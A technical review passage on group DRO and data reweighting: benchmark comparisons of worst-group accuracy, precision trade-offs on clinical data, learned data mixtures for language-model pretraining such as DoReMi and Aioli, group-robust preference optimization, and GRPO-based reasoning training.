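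Yang and colleagues conclude that current methods help with spurious correlation and class imbalance, bring little improvement under attribute imbalance, and do worse than ERM under attribute generalization. The table covers five datasets that each have a single kind of shift. The methods in the first three score columns use only class labels, and those in the last two use group labels where they exist.

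| Dataset | Kind of shift | ERM | Class resampling | Group DRO on classes | Group resampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | Spurious correlation | 82.1% | 81.0% | 83.1% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| MultiNLI | Attribute imbalance | 66.4% | 66.8% | 64.1% | 72.3% | 76.0% |
| MIMIC-CXR | Attribute imbalance | 68.6% | 67.5% | 67.4% | 71.9% | 74.4% |
| ImageNetBG | Attribute generalization | 76.8% | 77.7% | 76.4% | – | – |
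| Living17 | Attribute generalization | 27.7% | 31.4% | 31.1% | – | – |

As with last-layer retraining, missing group labels seem to be the main reason for the lack of progress on attribute imbalance. With these labels, group DRO gained 9.6 points over ERM on MultiNLI and 5.8 on MIMIC-CXR. Oracle selection is unlikely to explain these gains, because it raised ERM's score by less than half a point on each dataset.

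Living17, where the test images show subtypes of animals that were absent from training, gives a rough measure of noise. Its classes are equal in size, so the class weights are all one, and the class-weighted loss scored 27.7%, the same as ERM. Class resampling also has no imbalance to correct, but it scored 3.7 points higher. Differences of this size can apparently arise from the choice of settings or the randomness of training, so small gaps elsewhere in the benchmark may not mean much.

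In NICO++, some combinations of object and setting also have no training images. Even with known attributes, ERM scored 37.6% and group DRO 37.8%. Four other methods got exactly 40.0% with no variation across seeds, which suggests the worst group contains only a handful of test images. A dataset with hundreds of groups is likely to have a few very low scores by chance.

### More groups and more classes

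Joshi and colleagues compared ERM and eight methods for improving worst-group accuracy on five image datasets, again with 16 random settings per method. They reran the best three settings with three seeds each. The methods had more trouble closing the gap between average and worst-group accuracy when there were more groups. Having more classes meant that gains in worst-group accuracy came with larger drops in average accuracy.

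On their scene dataset, which has four classes and 16 groups, gains in worst-group accuracy came with lower average accuracy. In the version with slowly learned spurious objects, group balancing raised worst-group accuracy by 40.6 points over ERM but lowered average accuracy from 96.0% to 79.1%. Refitting the last layer gave 67.3% on the worst group and 79.9% on average. JTT had a higher average accuracy of 88.8%, but its worst-group accuracy was 14.1 points below that of group balancing. On Waterbirds, group DRO improved worst-group accuracy and lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points in the tests of Sagawa and colleagues.

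Group DRO can improve worst-group accuracy even with many groups. Sagawa and colleagues trained it on CelebA with deliberately poorly chosen groups, replacing gender with whether a person wears lipstick and adding four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and smiling. Together with hair colour, these attributes define 64 groups. Group DRO trained on these groups reached 78.9% worst-group accuracy on the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when trained on the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM with the same strong penalty.

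### Worst-group accuracy against precision

The appendix results for ERM and group DRO in Yang and colleagues' benchmark show how large the trade-off between worst-group accuracy and precision can be. The last column gives the calibration error, which measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from how often it is right.

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, ERM → group DRO | Worst-class precision | AUC | Calibration error |
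|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% → 78.6% | 60.7% → 70.9% | 0.910 → 0.955 | 12.9% → 9.1% |
| CelebA | 62.6% → 89.0% | 76.4% → 61.5% | 0.984 → 0.981 | 3.3% → 8.0% |
| CivilComments | 63.7% → 70.6% | 57.8% → 49.6% | 0.900 → 0.888 | 8.1% → 12.2% |
| MultiNLI | 66.8% → 76.0% | 76.0% → 74.7% | 0.936 → 0.937 | 8.1% → 9.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 68.9% → 74.4% | 71.1% → 68.7% | 0.852 → 0.837 | 3.4% → 4.7% |
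| MIMICNotes | 18.7% → 72.6% | 63.1% → 25.7% | 0.853 → 0.850 | 2.1% → 22.2% |

Precision fell on every dataset except Waterbirds. Half of the landbirds in the Waterbirds test set appear on water, and a network that relies on the background misclassifies many of them as waterbirds. Removing that reliance therefore improves both accuracy and precision.

MIMICNotes has the largest trade-off. About 95 of every 1,000 patients in the dataset die in hospital. Judging by the reported accuracies, ERM would identify about 20 of these 95 and raise about a dozen false alarms, while group DRO would identify about 73 and raise more than 200. Which model is better depends on what an alarm leads to. Many false alarms may be acceptable if each leads only to an extra check by a nurse, but may not be if each leads to a change in treatment.

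The AUC barely changed, so group DRO ranked patients by risk about as well as ERM did. Most of its apparent gain may come from a lower alarm threshold. A hospital might get much the same result by lowering the ERM model's threshold, and it would keep that model's better-calibrated probabilities. Worst-group accuracy can rise from a threshold change alone, even if the model has learned nothing better, so a comparison on clinical data should also report AUC within each group.

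### X-rays from two hospitals

CXRMultisite combines class imbalance with a spurious correlation. The task is to detect pneumonia in X-rays from two collections, and 90% of the pneumonia cases come from one collection while 90% of the healthy cases come from the other. Fewer than 2% of the images show pneumonia. ERM reached 98.3% average accuracy by classifying essentially every image as healthy, so its worst-group accuracy was zero.

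Correcting only the class imbalance produces a different failure. Balanced Softmax, a loss adjusted for class sizes, averaged 90.0% accuracy over the two classes but only 0.5% on the worst group. A rule that classified images only by the collection they came from would score 90% on each class and zero on the mismatched groups, so the network probably learned a similar rule. Selecting models by worst-class accuracy would favour such a network.

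Methods that used the group labels did better but remained far from usable. Group DRO scored 19.3%, the group-weighted loss 19.4% and DFR 22.2%, with variation of 8 to 14 points across seeds. The smallest group has only 574 of the 338,134 training images, so group labels and weights do not seem to be enough when the imbalance is this extreme.

### Patient records and tabular data

Studies of patient records have been less favourable to group DRO than the image benchmarks. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance over patient subpopulations* (2022), Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues used electronic health records to test how well several forms of DRO and of standard training predicted death in hospital, long stays and readmission within 30 days. With few exceptions, no approach did better for every patient group than ordinary training on all the data. Pfohl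 and colleagues suggest that improving predictions for a group may require more data from that group or less noisy measurements.

This result is compatible with the large gain on MIMICNotes, since that gain hardly shows in the AUC. Patient groups defined by age, sex or race also differ from the groups in Waterbirds. Each contains patients with and without the outcome, and a shortcut that works for some groups need not fail in others, so reweighting has less to correct.

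For tabular data, the choice of model may matter more than the choice of weights. *Subgroup Robustness Grows on Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) compared ensembles of decision trees with methods for robust and fair learning, across more than 340,000 model configurations on eight datasets. The tree ensembles did well on the worst subgroups, even compared with methods designed for that purpose. They also took less compute to train and were less sensitive to their settings. A method that beats a neural network trained with ERM on tabular data may therefore still do no better than a standard tree model.

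That caution applies to adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), whose published gains on census and law-school records were measured against small neural networks. It is also unclear how ARL compares with group DRO. Lahoti and colleagues tested ARL against χ² DRO and inverse-probability weights but not group DRO, and the comparisons by Sagawa, Idrissi, Yang, Joshi and their colleagues leave ARL out. CVaR, the closest method they include, is a poor substitute because it can put all its weight on scattered outliers, which ARL's adversary is designed to avoid. A fair test would give ARL and group DRO the same networks and tuning budget, and would include groups that vary in how well the other features identify them.

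## Reweighting in language-model training

Weights tend to lose their effect once a network fits all its training data. Language models rarely get that far in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. Changing the weights therefore still changes what the model learns. In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 8 billion parameters whose average loss on held-out text was still 1.40 per token, which corresponds to a probability of about 25% for the correct token. The run processed about 105 billion tokens from an 800 GB collection, probably about half of it, so the model had little chance to memorize most of the text.

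Language-model training also uses different kinds of groups. In pretraining they are text sources, such as web pages, code and scientific papers, and training on one source can lower the loss on another. In later stages they may be populations of annotators or sets of prompts of similar difficulty. Most of the studies aim for better average performance or a cheaper model, so they seldom report worst-group results.

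### Fixed rules for mixing text sources

A data mixture gives each source a share of the training tokens. Common choices are equal shares and shares proportional to each source's size. Temperature sampling is a compromise that makes the share of source i proportional to

p_i^(1/T)

where p_i is its share of the available text. T = 1 gives proportional shares, and a very large T gives nearly equal ones. This is the same flattening that stabilizes importance weights.

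*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lists the sampling temperatures of several multilingual models, which range from 1.43 for mBERT to 3.33 for XLM-R. If one language makes up 1% of the text and another makes up 99%, the smaller one gets 3.9% of the training tokens at T = 1.43 and 20% at T = 3.33. At the higher temperature, training would repeat the smaller language's text about 20 times as often as under proportional sampling, which can lead to overfitting. The UniMax rule therefore keeps the shares as equal as possible while capping the number of repeats.

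### How DoReMi learns a mixture

DoReMi uses group DRO to find a mixture and then trains the final model with fixed shares. It has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on a starting mixture.
2. Train a second model of the same size, called the proxy, with group DRO. The loss for each source is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's loss, known as the excess loss.
3. Average the group weights over all training steps, and use the averages as the shares for training a large model in the ordinary way.

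The subtraction serves the same purpose as in minimax regret, but the algorithm also sets the difference to zero on every token where it is negative. If the proxy's loss is 0.5 higher than the reference model's on one token and 0.5 lower on the next, the average difference is zero before this clipping and 0.25 after it. A source can therefore gain weight even when the two models have the same average loss on it.

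Xie and colleagues ran DoReMi on the Pile, a collection of 22 text sources, using reference and proxy models with 280 million parameters. The table shows how the shares of some sources changed.

| Source | Default share | DoReMi share |
|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| GitHub (code) | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| PubMed Central (medical papers) | 10.7% | 0.5% |
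| Scientific preprints | 10.5% | 0.4% |

With the new shares, the 8-billion-parameter model was on average 6.5 percentage points more accurate than the baseline on five question-answering and text-completion tasks. It reached the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% of the compute used to train the large one, so the net speedup was about 2.2 times.

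The loss also fell on all 22 sources, including the preprints, whose share was 29 times smaller. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text both need few examples, which leaves more training time for sources in between that help with everything else. Their numbers fit this explanation poorly, because the baseline's loss was 1.71 on its worst source and 1.64 on average. Most sources must therefore have had similar losses, which is surprising for a collection that ranges from code to e-mails.

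The gain also depended on the size of the proxy. The large model's average loss was 1.40 with shares from the 280-million-parameter proxy, but between 1.52 and 1.54 with shares from proxies of 70 million, 150 million and 1 billion parameters. All four losses were below the default mixture's 1.64, but the main result comes from the best of the four proxies. The largest proxy also favoured a different collection of web text, so the procedure does not seem to find a single good mixture.

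### The proxy against the model it guides

The experiments compare group DRO with the fixed weights derived from it. When the proxy and the final model had the same size and training length, the average losses on the Pile were as follows.

| Training | 280 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Default mixture | 2.32 | 1.87 |
| Group DRO (the proxy) | 2.27 | 2.02 |
| Fixed shares from DoReMi | 2.13 | 1.83 |

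Fixed shares did better than group DRO at both sizes, and the larger group DRO model did worse than the default mixture. However, the proxy samples all sources equally and multiplies the losses by the weights, while the final model samples each source according to its share, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the weights during training. Xie and colleagues suspect that this difference in sampling explains the gap, and they suggest a version of group DRO that changes the sampling rates instead.

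### Learned mixtures against equal shares

The Pile's default shares were a heuristic choice, so beating them does not show that a learned mixture beats a simple rule. On the GLaM dataset, Xie and colleagues used equal shares as the baseline, and the first round of DoReMi brought no clear gain in accuracy. A second round, with a reference model trained on the first round's mixture, matched the accuracy achieved with shares that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

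*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods with equal shares on six combinations of text sources, using models with 160 million parameters. The table shows the average test perplexity (e raised to the average loss per token) with equal shares. The other columns show the change from that figure, so negative numbers are improvements. The search tried up to ten fixed mixtures and kept the one with the lowest average validation loss.

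| Sources | Equal shares | DoReMi | Search over fixed shares | Aioli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprints, Stack Exchange | 16.5 | −0.31 | −0.40 | −0.21 |
| Code, web pages | 36.0 | +5.30 | −0.41 | −0.34 |
| Books, Stack Exchange | 47.2 | −0.22 | −0.65 | −0.44 |
| Preprints, books, Stack Exchange | 35.1 | −0.39 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Web pages, code, Wikipedia | 41.6 | +6.90 | +0.30 | −0.20 |
| All seven sources | 26.4 | +0.70 | +0.49 | −0.24 |

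DoReMi beat equal shares in three cases and lost in three, two of them by a wide margin, even though it used two extra training runs. The other existing methods in the test also lost to equal shares at least once. The test measured average perplexity, whereas DoReMi is designed to minimize the worst excess loss. The test is still relevant because DoReMi's published results include a better average.

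Chen, Hu and colleagues trace the failures to what each method assumes about the effect of one source on another. DoReMi raises a source's share when the model does badly on that source, as if training on it affected only its own loss. Their method, Aioli, measures the effects directly. In each round, it trains briefly on mixtures dominated by one source at a time and records the change in validation loss on every source. If A_ij is the drop in the loss on source i after training on source j, the update is

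new share of j ∝ old share of j × exp(η Σ_i A_ij)

where η is a step size. A source thus gains share if training on it helps the whole collection, whether or not its own loss is high. Across methods and datasets, those whose assumed effects were closer to the measured ones tended to do better, though the relationship was only moderately strong (R² = 0.49).

Aioli beat equal shares slightly in all six cases, lowering perplexity by 0.5% to 1.2%. It uses no extra training steps, although it needs additional evaluations during training, so this is close to a test of fixed against adaptive weights at equal compute. The search over fixed shares did better than Aioli in the first four cases. It failed in the last two, which is unsurprising with seven sources, since ten mixtures cover very little of the range of possible shares. Good fixed shares evidently exist for at least some of these datasets,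 but the adaptive method doesn't need ten runs to find a reasonable mixture.

Training many small models is not the only way to search. Some methods fit a formula to a few runs and use it to predict the loss for other mixtures. Data Mixing Laws, for instance, models the loss on source i as

c_i + b_i exp(−Σ_j A_ij k_j)

where k_j is the share of source j and the other constants are fitted. With ten runs to fit the formula, this beat equal shares in four of the six cases but was 1.64 perplexity points worse on all seven sources.

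The survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues is more favourable to learned mixtures. It cites extensive evidence that they outperform simple rules for a given training budget, though it also describes equal and proportional shares as strong baselines. Scale may explain part of the disagreement, because the models in the Aioli tests trained on about 80 million tokens, or 655 million for the seven-source set, compared with 105 billion in the DoReMi experiments. According to the survey, code and mathematics are most useful when the training budget is small, while varied web text becomes more useful as the budget grows. A mixture learned in a short run may therefore be wrong for a long one, and a change of model or data can require learning it again.

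Chen, Hu and colleagues studied this problem by limiting the extra training to half of one full run. Letting Aioli adjust the resulting shares during the final run improved results in 28 of 30 combinations of method and dataset. Perplexity fell by 1.2 points on average, but a third of the total improvement came from a single case in which the learned shares were very poor.

*Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ for Speech Representation Learning* (Khan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) also compares equal and adaptive weights. Its groups are four random codebooks, each of which turns the same audio into a different set of labels for the model to predict. After pretraining and fine-tuning on five languages, the average word error rate was 8.9% with equal weights and 9.1% with unpenalized group DRO, which put all its weight on the hardest codebook. A KL penalty on uneven weights lowered group DRO's error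 rate to 8.4% at the best of three penalty strengths.

Khan and colleagues kept the other settings fixed, but the gain is hard to attribute to the weights. In their example for the penalized method, the weights ranged only from 23% to 28%. Half of the improvement came from Portuguese, which had less than four hours of test audio. They also compared the penalty strengths on the test sets.

### Annotators who disagree

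After pretraining, developers often train a model on human preferences. Annotators compare two answers to a prompt, and training makes the model favour the answers they prefer. If preferences differ between populations, such as those of different countries, unweighted training mostly fits the preferences of the largest population.

Ramesh and colleagues proposed group-robust preference optimization in 2024 for cases where each comparison comes with a population label. Their method builds on direct preference optimization, which trains the model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

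−log σ(β [log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))])

Here π is the model's probability for an answer, π_ref is that probability before this training, σ is the logistic function, and β sets how far the model may move from its starting point. The robust version applies group DRO to this loss, treating each population as a group.

As elsewhere in group DRO, a population can receive more weight because of loss that no model can remove. The lowest possible average loss is about 0.20 for a population whose members agree on 95% of comparisons, and about 0.67 for one whose members agree on only 60%. Subtracting a baseline, as in DoReMi, would reduce the problem. A large model that makes several passes over a small set of comparisons could also memorize individual judgements, and the weights might then lose their effect.

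Max-min RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in the same year, does not need population labels. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) first fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to produce answers with high reward. The max-min version infers clusters of annotators with similar preferences and fits a separate reward model r_u to each cluster u. It then solves

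max over π of min over u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the KL term penalizes moving far from the starting model.

How much the majority loses depends on whether a good compromise exists. Suppose there is no KL penalty, and 90% of annotators prefer a brief answer while 10% prefer a detailed one. A possible compromise is a third answer that opens with a summary and then gives details.

| Answer | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | Average reward |
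|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Detailed | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Summary, then details | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Ordinary training picks the brief answer. Max-min training picks the third, which raises the minority's reward by 0.8 and lowers the majority's by 0.2. Any fixed weight between 20% and 80% on the minority would also pick the third answer. Without that answer, max-min training would give the brief and detailed answers half the time each. Both populations would then have a reward of 0.5, so the average over all annotators would also be 0.5, down from 0.9 under ordinary training.

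The result also depends on the zero point of each population's rewards. Comparisons determine only differences between rewards, so adding 0.5 to all of the minority's rewards would fit the data equally well, but the max-min solution would change to the brief answer half the time and the third answer otherwise. The preference data cannot settle how to compare rewards across populations, so anyone who uses this objective has to decide.

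### Grouping prompts by how often the model solves them

Reinforcement learning for reasoning uses problems with answers that a program can check. The model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the correct ones more likely. In a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), each group is the set of answers to one prompt. The method has no worst-group objective, so it is not a form of group DRO. Group-robust preference optimization, a different method, is also abbreviated GRPO.

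GRPO gives each answer an advantage, its reward r_j relative to the other answers:

A_j = (r_j − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If one of four answers is correct and gets a reward of 1, and the other three get −1, the advantages are 1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each of the others. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides almost no training signal.

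In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) add group DRO to this method. Prompt-GDRO sorts prompts into ten bins by current pass rate, an estimate of how often at least one of eight answers is correct. Prompts move between bins as the model improves, but only after their pass rate crosses a boundary by some margin, so that chance results don't move them back and forth. Prompt-GDRO keeps a running average S_b of the loss in each bin b and multiplies the advantages of that bin's prompts by exp(0.65 S_b), up to a cap of 15.

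Group DRO shifted weight towards bins 6 to 8, where the pass rate is between 60% and 90%, although it should favour the hardest bin. The method therefore acts more like a curriculum of partly solved problems than like protection for the worst group. Extra weight could hardly help with unsolved problems, because their advantage is zero and reweighting leaves it at zero.

The definition of the loss may be another reason. The loss is calculated from the advantages, which always average zero for each prompt. Until an update changes the model from the version that generated the answers, every prompt therefore has a loss of zero, apart from a small penalty for diverging from the starting model. If the code follows the equations, S_b is a poor measure of difficulty.

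A second method, Rollout-GDRO, changes how many answers the model writes for prompts in each bin instead of changing the weights, while keeping the average at four. Panaganti and colleagues show that the noise in the updates is lowest when the number of answers per prompt is proportional to the square root of the bin's variance. For two equally common bins with variances of 1 and 9, the model would write two answers for each prompt in the first bin and six for each in the second, which lowers the noise by 20% compared with writing four for every prompt.

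They trained three sizes of the Qwen3 language model on about 14,000 mathematics problems. The table shows how often at least one of eight answers to a benchmark problem was correct.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

Panaganti and colleagues report relative gains of 9% to 13%, or 4.9 to 7.4 percentage points. The results are for each run's best checkpoint, which may overstate the performance of methods whose scores fluctuate. Both methods keep the average number of answers per prompt fixed, but their bookkeeping adds time. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the stage that computes the advantages took 0.36 seconds per step with Prompt-GDRO and 0.45 with Rollout-GDRO, compared with 0.04 for ordinary GRPO.

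The main results are averages, but a smaller test on the MATH benchmark measured accuracy on the worst group. It was 33.9% with ordinary GRPO, 37.7% with a version of group DRO that used the benchmark's own categories, and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. The version with fixed categories concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, while Prompt-GDRO kept about 24 active.

The only fixed rule in the main comparison is equal weighting. A stronger baseline would set each prompt's weight from its pass rate, using a formula chosen before training that gives the most weight to partly solved problems. This rule would need the same pass-rate estimates as group DRO but no adversary, so it would help separate the benefit of group DRO from the benefit of giving less weight to problems the model always or never solves.
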